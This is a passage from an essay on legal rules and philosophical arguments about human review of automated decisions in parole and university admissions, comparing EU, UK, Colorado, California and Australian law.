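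A separate California law makes state agencies report their high-risk systems for an inventory. It covers systems that "assist or replace" human decisions, so advisory scores count. Public.Law's *Government Code section 11546.45.5* shows that it applies to the parole board and California State University but not to the University of California. The law gives the people affected no new right to a review.

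The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), published in June, is the first edition to list any systems. It lists six in use, including three at the prison department and two at California State University, which uses Proctorio and Turnitin's AI detector. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the state had failed to disclose some of the six a year earlier. The agencies themselves decide whether their systems meet the definition, so the list may be incomplete.

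The California Static Risk Assessment uses facts such as age, sex and criminal record to predict whether a prisoner will be arrested for a felony within three years of release, and gives a score from 1 to 5. A score of 5 makes a prisoner ineligible for programmes that let people serve the last part of a sentence in the community.

The prison department cannot change a score that the computer has calculated. A prisoner who disputes one must appeal to the county that reported his criminal history. That might help if the county recorded a conviction by mistake, but the county cannot consider whether a correct record gives a misleading picture of him now. If staff calculate the score by hand, he can use the department's normal appeal process, so two prisoners with the same score may have different rights of appeal.

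The department gives staff more discretion over its other tools. They can override COMPAS, which California uses mainly to choose rehabilitation programmes. Parole officers can also depart from a computed recommendation on whether to keep somebody on parole or discharge them, if they give reasons. At California State University, a human has to review every essay that Turnitin flags before any disciplinary action, and students can appeal. For Proctorio, the inventory mentions a right of appeal but no human review before disciplinary action.

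### Australia's duty to disclose

Australia will introduce a much lighter requirement on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the federal Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect people, or to do something substantially and directly related to making them. They must name the kinds of decision and personal information involved, but need not explain individual decisions or offer human review. The act generally does not cover state authorities, so it excludes state prisons and most public universities, probably including Edith Cowan. Australian Catholic University, a private institution, should have to comply.

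### Two refusals under each law

Suppose Martin applies for parole. A program uses his criminal record to rate him as high risk. An official who is free to ignore the rating spends two minutes on his case and refuses him parole. Over the past year, she has refused 98 of the 100 prisoners with that rating.

Sofia applies for an economics degree. A model trained on former students gives her 46 out of 100, based on her marks and her school. The university's computer rejects everybody below 50, and nobody opens her application. The table shows how the laws on automated decisions would treat them in December 2026, leaving aside any other right of appeal.

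| | Martin's parole | Sofia's university place |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Unlawful if the score effectively decided the case, unless a law authorises this and he can obtain human intervention | Unlawful unless it was necessary for a contract, she explicitly consented or a law authorised it |
| United Kingdom | If the official's involvement was not meaningful, he can ask for a proper review, or the authority must carry one out | Generally lawful, but she can give her side and have a human reconsider |
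| Colorado | Not covered | New rights begin in January 2027, including human review where commercially reasonable |
| California | The agency should list the program in the inventory, but he gets no review | No review; from January 2027 she has some rights if the university is a large enough business |
| Australia | Probably not covered | At most, a general notice in the university's privacy policy from 10 December |

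Sofia's case is straightforward in Europe because nobody looked at her application. Martin's is much harder, though he may have more to lose. He would have to show that the two minutes the official spent on his case were not real involvement, and she could reply that she read the file, agreed with the rating and would have refused him anyway.

The 98 refusals support Martin but don't settle the matter. She may be reading the cases if the two prisoners she released had persuasive reports in their files, but probably isn't if she released them by mistake. Martin can't see the other files, so he would need a regulator or court to obtain them. It would also help to know how often she refuses prisoners with similar records when she hasn't seen a rating.

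If Martin wins, the usual remedy is a new decision, and a careful official may refuse him again. If Sofia asks a British university for a human review, a lecturer may read her application three weeks later and conclude that she should have had an offer. By then the course may be full. The law entitles her to have somebody reconsider the refusal, but it does not expressly require the university to keep a place free in the meantime.

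## Arguments for and against a right to a human decision

European and British laws would let Sofia ask for a human, but they mostly rest on the assumption that having one is worthwhile. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether it is, and about what exactly the right would entitle people to.

Some human involvement is unavoidable, since people choose the data and the formula. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq therefore argues that the right makes sense only if a person judges the case after the computer has classified it. This still leaves open how much that person must do. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues from human dignity that people should keep the "final say or review" where liberty or life chances are at stake. These two roles are very different, because somebody with the final say decides every case, while a reviewer may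 see only the cases of people who complain.

Appealing to "dignity" doesn't settle whether people should have a right to a human decision, because the word is vague. Huq cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five different senses. The more specific arguments are easier to test.

### Judgement on one's own case

The argument from individual assessment has four premises:

1. An authority that makes a serious decision about somebody owes them a judgement on the facts of their own case.
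2. A formula considers only the facts its designers listed in advance, and weighs them by what happened to other people.
3. Sooner or later, a case will depend on a fact that nobody listed.
4. Only a person can recognise such a fact and decide how much it matters.

If all four are true, a person must judge each case. Reuben Binns, who led the interview study of computer refusals, has defended human involvement in roughly this way, according to Green (2021), a critical study of rules on human oversight. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) adds that the law has traditionally earned its credibility by examining the individual closely, whereas a predictive algorithm gets its authority from patterns in a population.

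Human decision-makers also generalise. A parole board member who finds a job offer reassuring is relying on a belief about how other prisoners with jobs behaved, and probably couldn't say how strong the pattern is. Huq points out that a computer can also be given facts particular to one case, and that an official may rely on general patterns. If it is wrong to judge somebody by what others did, it is wrong when people do it too, and they often have a less accurate idea of the pattern.

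People can set aside a generalisation when they hear something new. Suppose a board member believes that heavy drinkers reoffend, then learns that a prisoner drank only in the year after his son died. She can decide that her usual belief doesn't fit him. A formula with a box for "alcohol problem" gives him the same points as everyone else with that box ticked. The human advantage depends on her hearing about the son and being willing to change her mind.

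The fourth premise is weaker than it used to be. A large language model can read a letter about the dead son even though nobody planned for one, and its answer may well reflect what the letter says. Researchers would have to test whether it gives the letter a sensible weight. The argument still works against a fixed formula, but it no longer rules out every computer system.

Statistics also seem more objectionable for some purposes than for others. Huq illustrates this with an idea from the philosopher Martin Smith about a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of that statistic, while a friend believes it because she is looking at the screen. If the screen is actually another colour, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight, because her belief, unlike his, depended on the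 screen's actual colour.

Huq thinks the difference matters when an authority holds somebody responsible for a past act, because punishing people on statistics alone does not deter them. A university that punished a student because nine-tenths of his class had cheated would give him no reason to stay honest. An AI detector at least examines his own essay, so it is more like the friend, except for students whose natural style it flags whether or not they cheat. A parole board, however, has to predict the future, which nobody can observe, and Huq sees no obvious objection to using statistics for that.

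In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera disagrees, arguing that predictive tools in criminal justice infringe the right to be treated as an individual even if they are fair and accurate. The argument relies on negative retributivism, the theory that the state may punish people only if they deserve it, and no more than they deserve. A defender of parole scores could reply that the court has already set a deserved sentence and that refusing parole only makes the prisoner serve it. Sabera's objection also seems to apply to a panel that keeps someone in prison because of its own forecast, which would make it an argument against prediction by people as well as by tools.

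### Somebody to answer for the decision

People who lose something important through an official decision are entitled to reasons, and to somebody who takes responsibility if the reasons are bad. A computer cannot take responsibility, because nobody can discipline it or make it ashamed. On this argument, a person must make the decision.

Even when a formula makes the decision, the institution can publish the formula, explain how it produced the result, correct mistakes and pay compensation, so the need for explanation and redress doesn't require a human to decide. Huq argues that the designers' reasons are built into a tool before it classifies anybody, and that officials may find these reasons harder to manipulate afterwards than a judge's. People also make many decisions without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court, for instance, typically doesn't explain why it declines to hear an appeal.

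An institution can explain how it reached a result even if nobody judged that the result was right. Ofqual could have shown the girl at the top of the class of 20 how she got an A, but it couldn't have named anyone who thought an A was the right grade for her. The general reasons for a rule don't show that it suits every case. This supports requiring somebody to answer when a person challenges a result, which is a weaker requirement than having somebody decide every case.

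The person who answers for a decision also needs some power over what went wrong. Suppose an official has two minutes per case and cannot see the tool's formula. If her managers hold her responsible for a bad refusal, the prisoner has somebody to blame, but the people who bought the tool and set her workload avoid responsibility.

### A judge who could stand in the prisoner's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgement on grounds that would hold even if computers became better at judging. They start from the idea that citizens of a democracy govern themselves as equals. Those who judge must therefore, they argue, be open to judgement themselves, so that the roles could in principle be reversed. They conclude that a computer should not be the judge because it can never be in the defendant's position.

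One argument for a right to a human decision uses the criminal jury as its main example. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day face a jury on the same charge, and knowing this may make her take more care. On this view, machines should not judge criminal cases unless they can also be defendants.

But most judges run little risk of going to prison, and a professor who selects students already has a degree. One could answer that the judge is subject to the same criminal law as everybody else, however unlikely she is to break it. That is little to have in common with a prisoner, though, and a judge who has never been poor or addicted may feel no closer to him just because the police could, in theory, arrest her too. If it matters that the roles could realistically be reversed, a state has as much reason to appoint former prisoners to its parole board as to keep computers out.

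Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility is valuable because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For example, a human judge exempt from her own rulings might favour her own class, while a program belongs to no class. The program could still reproduce the preferences in old decisions, as GRADE did, so someone would have to show that it achieved the same end.

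In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) call their reason "deontic", meaning that it holds whatever the results. They would presumably deny that reversibility is only a means. The disagreement is then about whether judgement by an equal matters in itself, which evidence about outcomes cannot settle. Either way, the argument is stronger for prisons than for universities, because the state imprisons people in the name of all its citizens.

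### Change and mercy

Parole and admission decisions both depend on what a person may become, but a score is based on how other people with a similar past turned out. A prisoner may have changed in a way that no database records, and a pupil with poor marks may have found a subject she loves. This is a good reason to let people add facts, but designers could also include some evidence of change in a score, as the US prison service does with PATTERN.

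Mercy is harder to fit into a score because it means treating people more gently than they deserve. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that a humane legal system needs mercy, that role-reversibility makes mercy easier to show, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. Brennan-Marquez returned to the subject in a February 2026 lecture. The summary in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) more cautiously describes mercy as "far harder to automate" than justice.

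Mercy is difficult to automate. Suppose a program releases every prisoner with less than six months to live. The rule may be humane, and the lawmakers who wrote it may have been merciful. But the rule gives a dying prisoner a right to release, so whoever applies it is giving him what he is owed rather than showing him mercy.

An official who is free to show mercy can also act on prejudice. She may pity a young man who reminds her of her son and see the next one only as a criminal. *Mercy in Context* (Gray, 2024) lists philosophers and lawyers who argue for and against mercy. Jeffrie Murphy called it a vice that grows out of dangerous sentimentality, and Dan Markel argued that it breaks a norm of fair dealing towards both victim and offender. Its defenders include Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff.

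Huq provides some evidence for the worry about prejudice. Federal judges in the United States had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked much like a simple formula until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Judges may have had good reasons for some of their departures from the guidelines, but a wider racial gap would suggest that they did not show mercy even-handedly.

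Huq also argues that mercy can't be the basis of a right, since nobody is entitled to it. But a prisoner can have a right to put his case to somebody who can show mercy without having a right to receive it, just as people may apply for a pardon. The state could reduce the danger of prejudice by letting reviewers make decisions more lenient but not harsher, and by publishing figures on whom they help, though a prisoner whom nobody pities would still be at a disadvantage.

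In admissions, mercy can also harm other applicants. If a course is full, a selector who makes an exception for one applicant takes the place from another, who will probably never find out.

### Huq's case for a better machine

Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq, who takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, admits that it is troubling. But he thinks a story about one corrected error is a poor guide to policy, because reviewers who correct errors will also make them.

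Suppose, with invented figures, that a program refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Two hundred appeal, including 40 of the 100 who were wrongly refused. The reviewer corrects 30 of those 40 wrong refusals but also reverses 40 of the 160 correct ones, so the number of errors rises from 100 to 110. If the reviewer had reversed only 16 correct refusals, the number would have fallen to 86. In both cases, 60 wrongly refused applicants never appealed.

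Huq expects wealth, class and education to be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he gives the example of wealthy parents who successfully contest their children's deservedly low grades. He also cites two studies in which probation officers changed computed risk ratings and made them less accurate overall.

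Huq would therefore replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. Statisticians call a score calibrated if its forecasts match what happens, but Huq means something broader, which he only sketches. The tool must not depend on flawed data and must meet the industry's usual standards. He leaves for later what due process, privacy and equality would require of it. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the idea more simply as a right to better decisions from either humans or machines. Some scholars go further and would sometimes require authorities to automate when a tool outperforms people.

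Such a right could have helped prisoners in Louisiana and New York find out whether TIGER and COMPAS work. It might not have helped Calvin Alexander, because even a sound tool will rate some harmless people as moderate risks, and Louisiana would still have refused him a hearing. Calibration also doesn't determine where the threshold for a hearing should be.

Huq accepts some of these limits. He doesn't think machines are suited to decisions with an ethical component, or to cases where there is too little data or nothing measurable to predict. He treats parole as a prediction, which broadly fits the law in England and Wales but not in New York, where the board may refuse release because of the crime itself. Treating admission as a prediction also doesn't fit a university that offers places partly as a reward.

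Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue against the claim that machines should decide because people do it worse. They say decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready for and may never be. Relying on what is easy to count can also change what the decision is about. If a university replaces interviews with a formula based on marks, it may predict first-year results better. But the interviewers may have been looking for curiosity, and judging both methods by how well they predict exam results would treat that as a mistake.

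### Green's doubts about human oversight

Green also distrusts case-by-case review, but he concludes that some tools should not be used at all. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. These policies rest on the assumption that people can recognize and correct an algorithm's errors, but the evidence he reviews suggests that they mostly can't. People tend to accept poor advice from a computer, and when they overrule it, they often make the result worse. Explanations may increase their trust without helping them spot errors. In a 2025 newspaper interview about a different kind of system, software that bans email accounts, he gave a simpler reason that oversight fails, which is that overseers have many cases and tight schedules (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

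If reviewers cannot review decisions effectively, requiring human review may do more harm than good. Green argues that it gives the public a false sense of security and helps agencies adopt tools they could not otherwise defend. In *Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin court knew of doubts about COMPAS and relied on judges to read the warnings and use their discretion. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company can also blame the person who approved the result.

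He would require an agency to justify its tool before using it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision, given how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. If it promised human oversight, it would need evidence that this kind of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

Two newer experiments, one by Lee and colleagues and one in Catalonia, had results slightly more favorable to human decision-makers. But Green doubts that people can tell which advice is bad, and neither experiment shows that they can.

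Democratic approval may also protect people less than he hopes. Louisiana's legislature passed the low-risk rule in nine days. The demand for evidence would have been more useful there, because the state would have had to explain why a tool built to allocate rehabilitation should decide who gets a parole hearing. Even a well-justified tool will sometimes be wrong, and approving it in advance gives the people affected no way to correct its mistakes.

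### Three hard cases

Suppose a program refuses Nadia a university place, and a lecturer who read the same file would have refused her for the same reasons. Nadia is no worse off in practice, but she has lost a safeguard, because the lecturer might have noticed something if her file had been different, or made an exception. That safeguard matters even when it does not change the result. But a lecturer who skims 200 files and always follows the marks does not provide it, and his refusal is hardly better than the program's.

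A human decision could be worse than an automated one. Huq points out that having a powerful stranger examine one's flaws can be humiliating, and that an impersonal refusal may spare people this. A prisoner who has had to discuss his childhood with three strangers may agree. Only the argument from role-reversibility would still support a human decision if the human were certain to say no.

Suppose a university admits everyone who scores at least 60 out of 100 in a multiple-choice maths exam. A computer marks the papers and rejects the other applicants. Few people would object, even though no person has judged any applicant's case. The first premise of the argument from individual assessment is therefore too strong if it means that a person must weigh all the facts about everyone.

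Candidates for a university entrance exam know the pass mark in advance, earn their marks with their own answers and can perhaps retake the exam. A candidate who scores 59 may think a pass mark of 60 is arbitrary, but she can't complain that the university judged her by other people's results. Prisoners assessed by a risk score have few of these advantages. But even an exam needs a person available to decide what to do if a candidate falls ill halfway through.

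The third case is the hardest for defenders of human decisions. Laqueur and Copus estimated, on their cautious assumption, that New York could have released 49% of prisoners instead of 20% without a higher arrest rate. If a tool could do this reliably, insisting on the board's judgement would keep 290 more of every 1,000 prisoners in prison. That is a serious harm to the people the right is supposed to protect. A board member who seriously imagined herself in the prisoner's place would probably choose the tool.

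The state could avoid much of the conflict by letting the tool approve releases and requiring a person to make every refusal. Nobody would then stay in prison because of a computer's decision alone. This arrangement suits prisons better than selective universities, where each automatic offer leaves fewer places for other applicants, because releasing one prisoner does not prevent the release of another.

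This arrangement also has drawbacks. More releases at the same arrest rate mean more arrests in total, and victims may want a person to consider the case before the prisoner leaves. A board might also assume there was good reason not to release the prisoners the tool did not select.

### What a reviewer needs

People often call for human review without working out what the reviewer would do. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analysed submissions to a public consultation, found that few addressed whether procedures designed to catch human errors would also catch a computer's. Somebody also has to decide which rules the reviewer should follow when making a new decision. The eight objections to computed decisions suggest what a review would have to include.

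| Objection | What the review must include |
|---|---|
| The score is inaccurate or biased | Figures on how often the tool is wrong, and for whom, and a way to have it corrected or withdrawn |
| It judges one person by what others did | Evidence about this person, such as an interview or a sample of work |
| It leaves out facts that matter | A chance to add facts, under a rule that allows them to change the result |
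| The threshold or weights seem arbitrary | A stated reason for them, and the power to depart from them |
| It counts things the person can't control | The power to discount those things, and advice on what would improve the result |
| Nobody listens | A hearing or written exchange before the decision is final, with a reply to the person's main points |
| The process is demeaning | Enough time and privacy to treat the person with respect |
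| A machine should not make moral decisions about people | A person who decides the case afresh, instead of only checking for errors |

Human review does little good when an eligibility rule decides the case. Huq notes that the law often fixes in advance which facts count, and a reviewer then cannot act on a new fact, however sympathetic she is. In such cases, as in Louisiana, lawmakers have to change the rule before review can help.

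It also matters whether reviewers see the computer's judgement before reaching their own. Green discusses having them reach their own first, as reviewers did in the first trial of GRADE. This takes longer. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 1,000 refusals would take about 333 hours, compared with 33 hours at two minutes each.

An authority that reviews only the refusals people challenge will save time but miss people who don't know how to complain. It could also review a random sample of the unchallenged refusals. If a reviewer checked 50 out of 1,000 and would have accepted 10 of them, the authority would have reason to suspect that about 200 of the 1,000 were wrong. It would still have to find out whether the reviewer or the tool was right, for instance by asking a second reviewer who had seen neither result.

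A university applicant's review also has to happen before the course is full. A prisoner whose review takes six months may spend those months in prison even if he wins.
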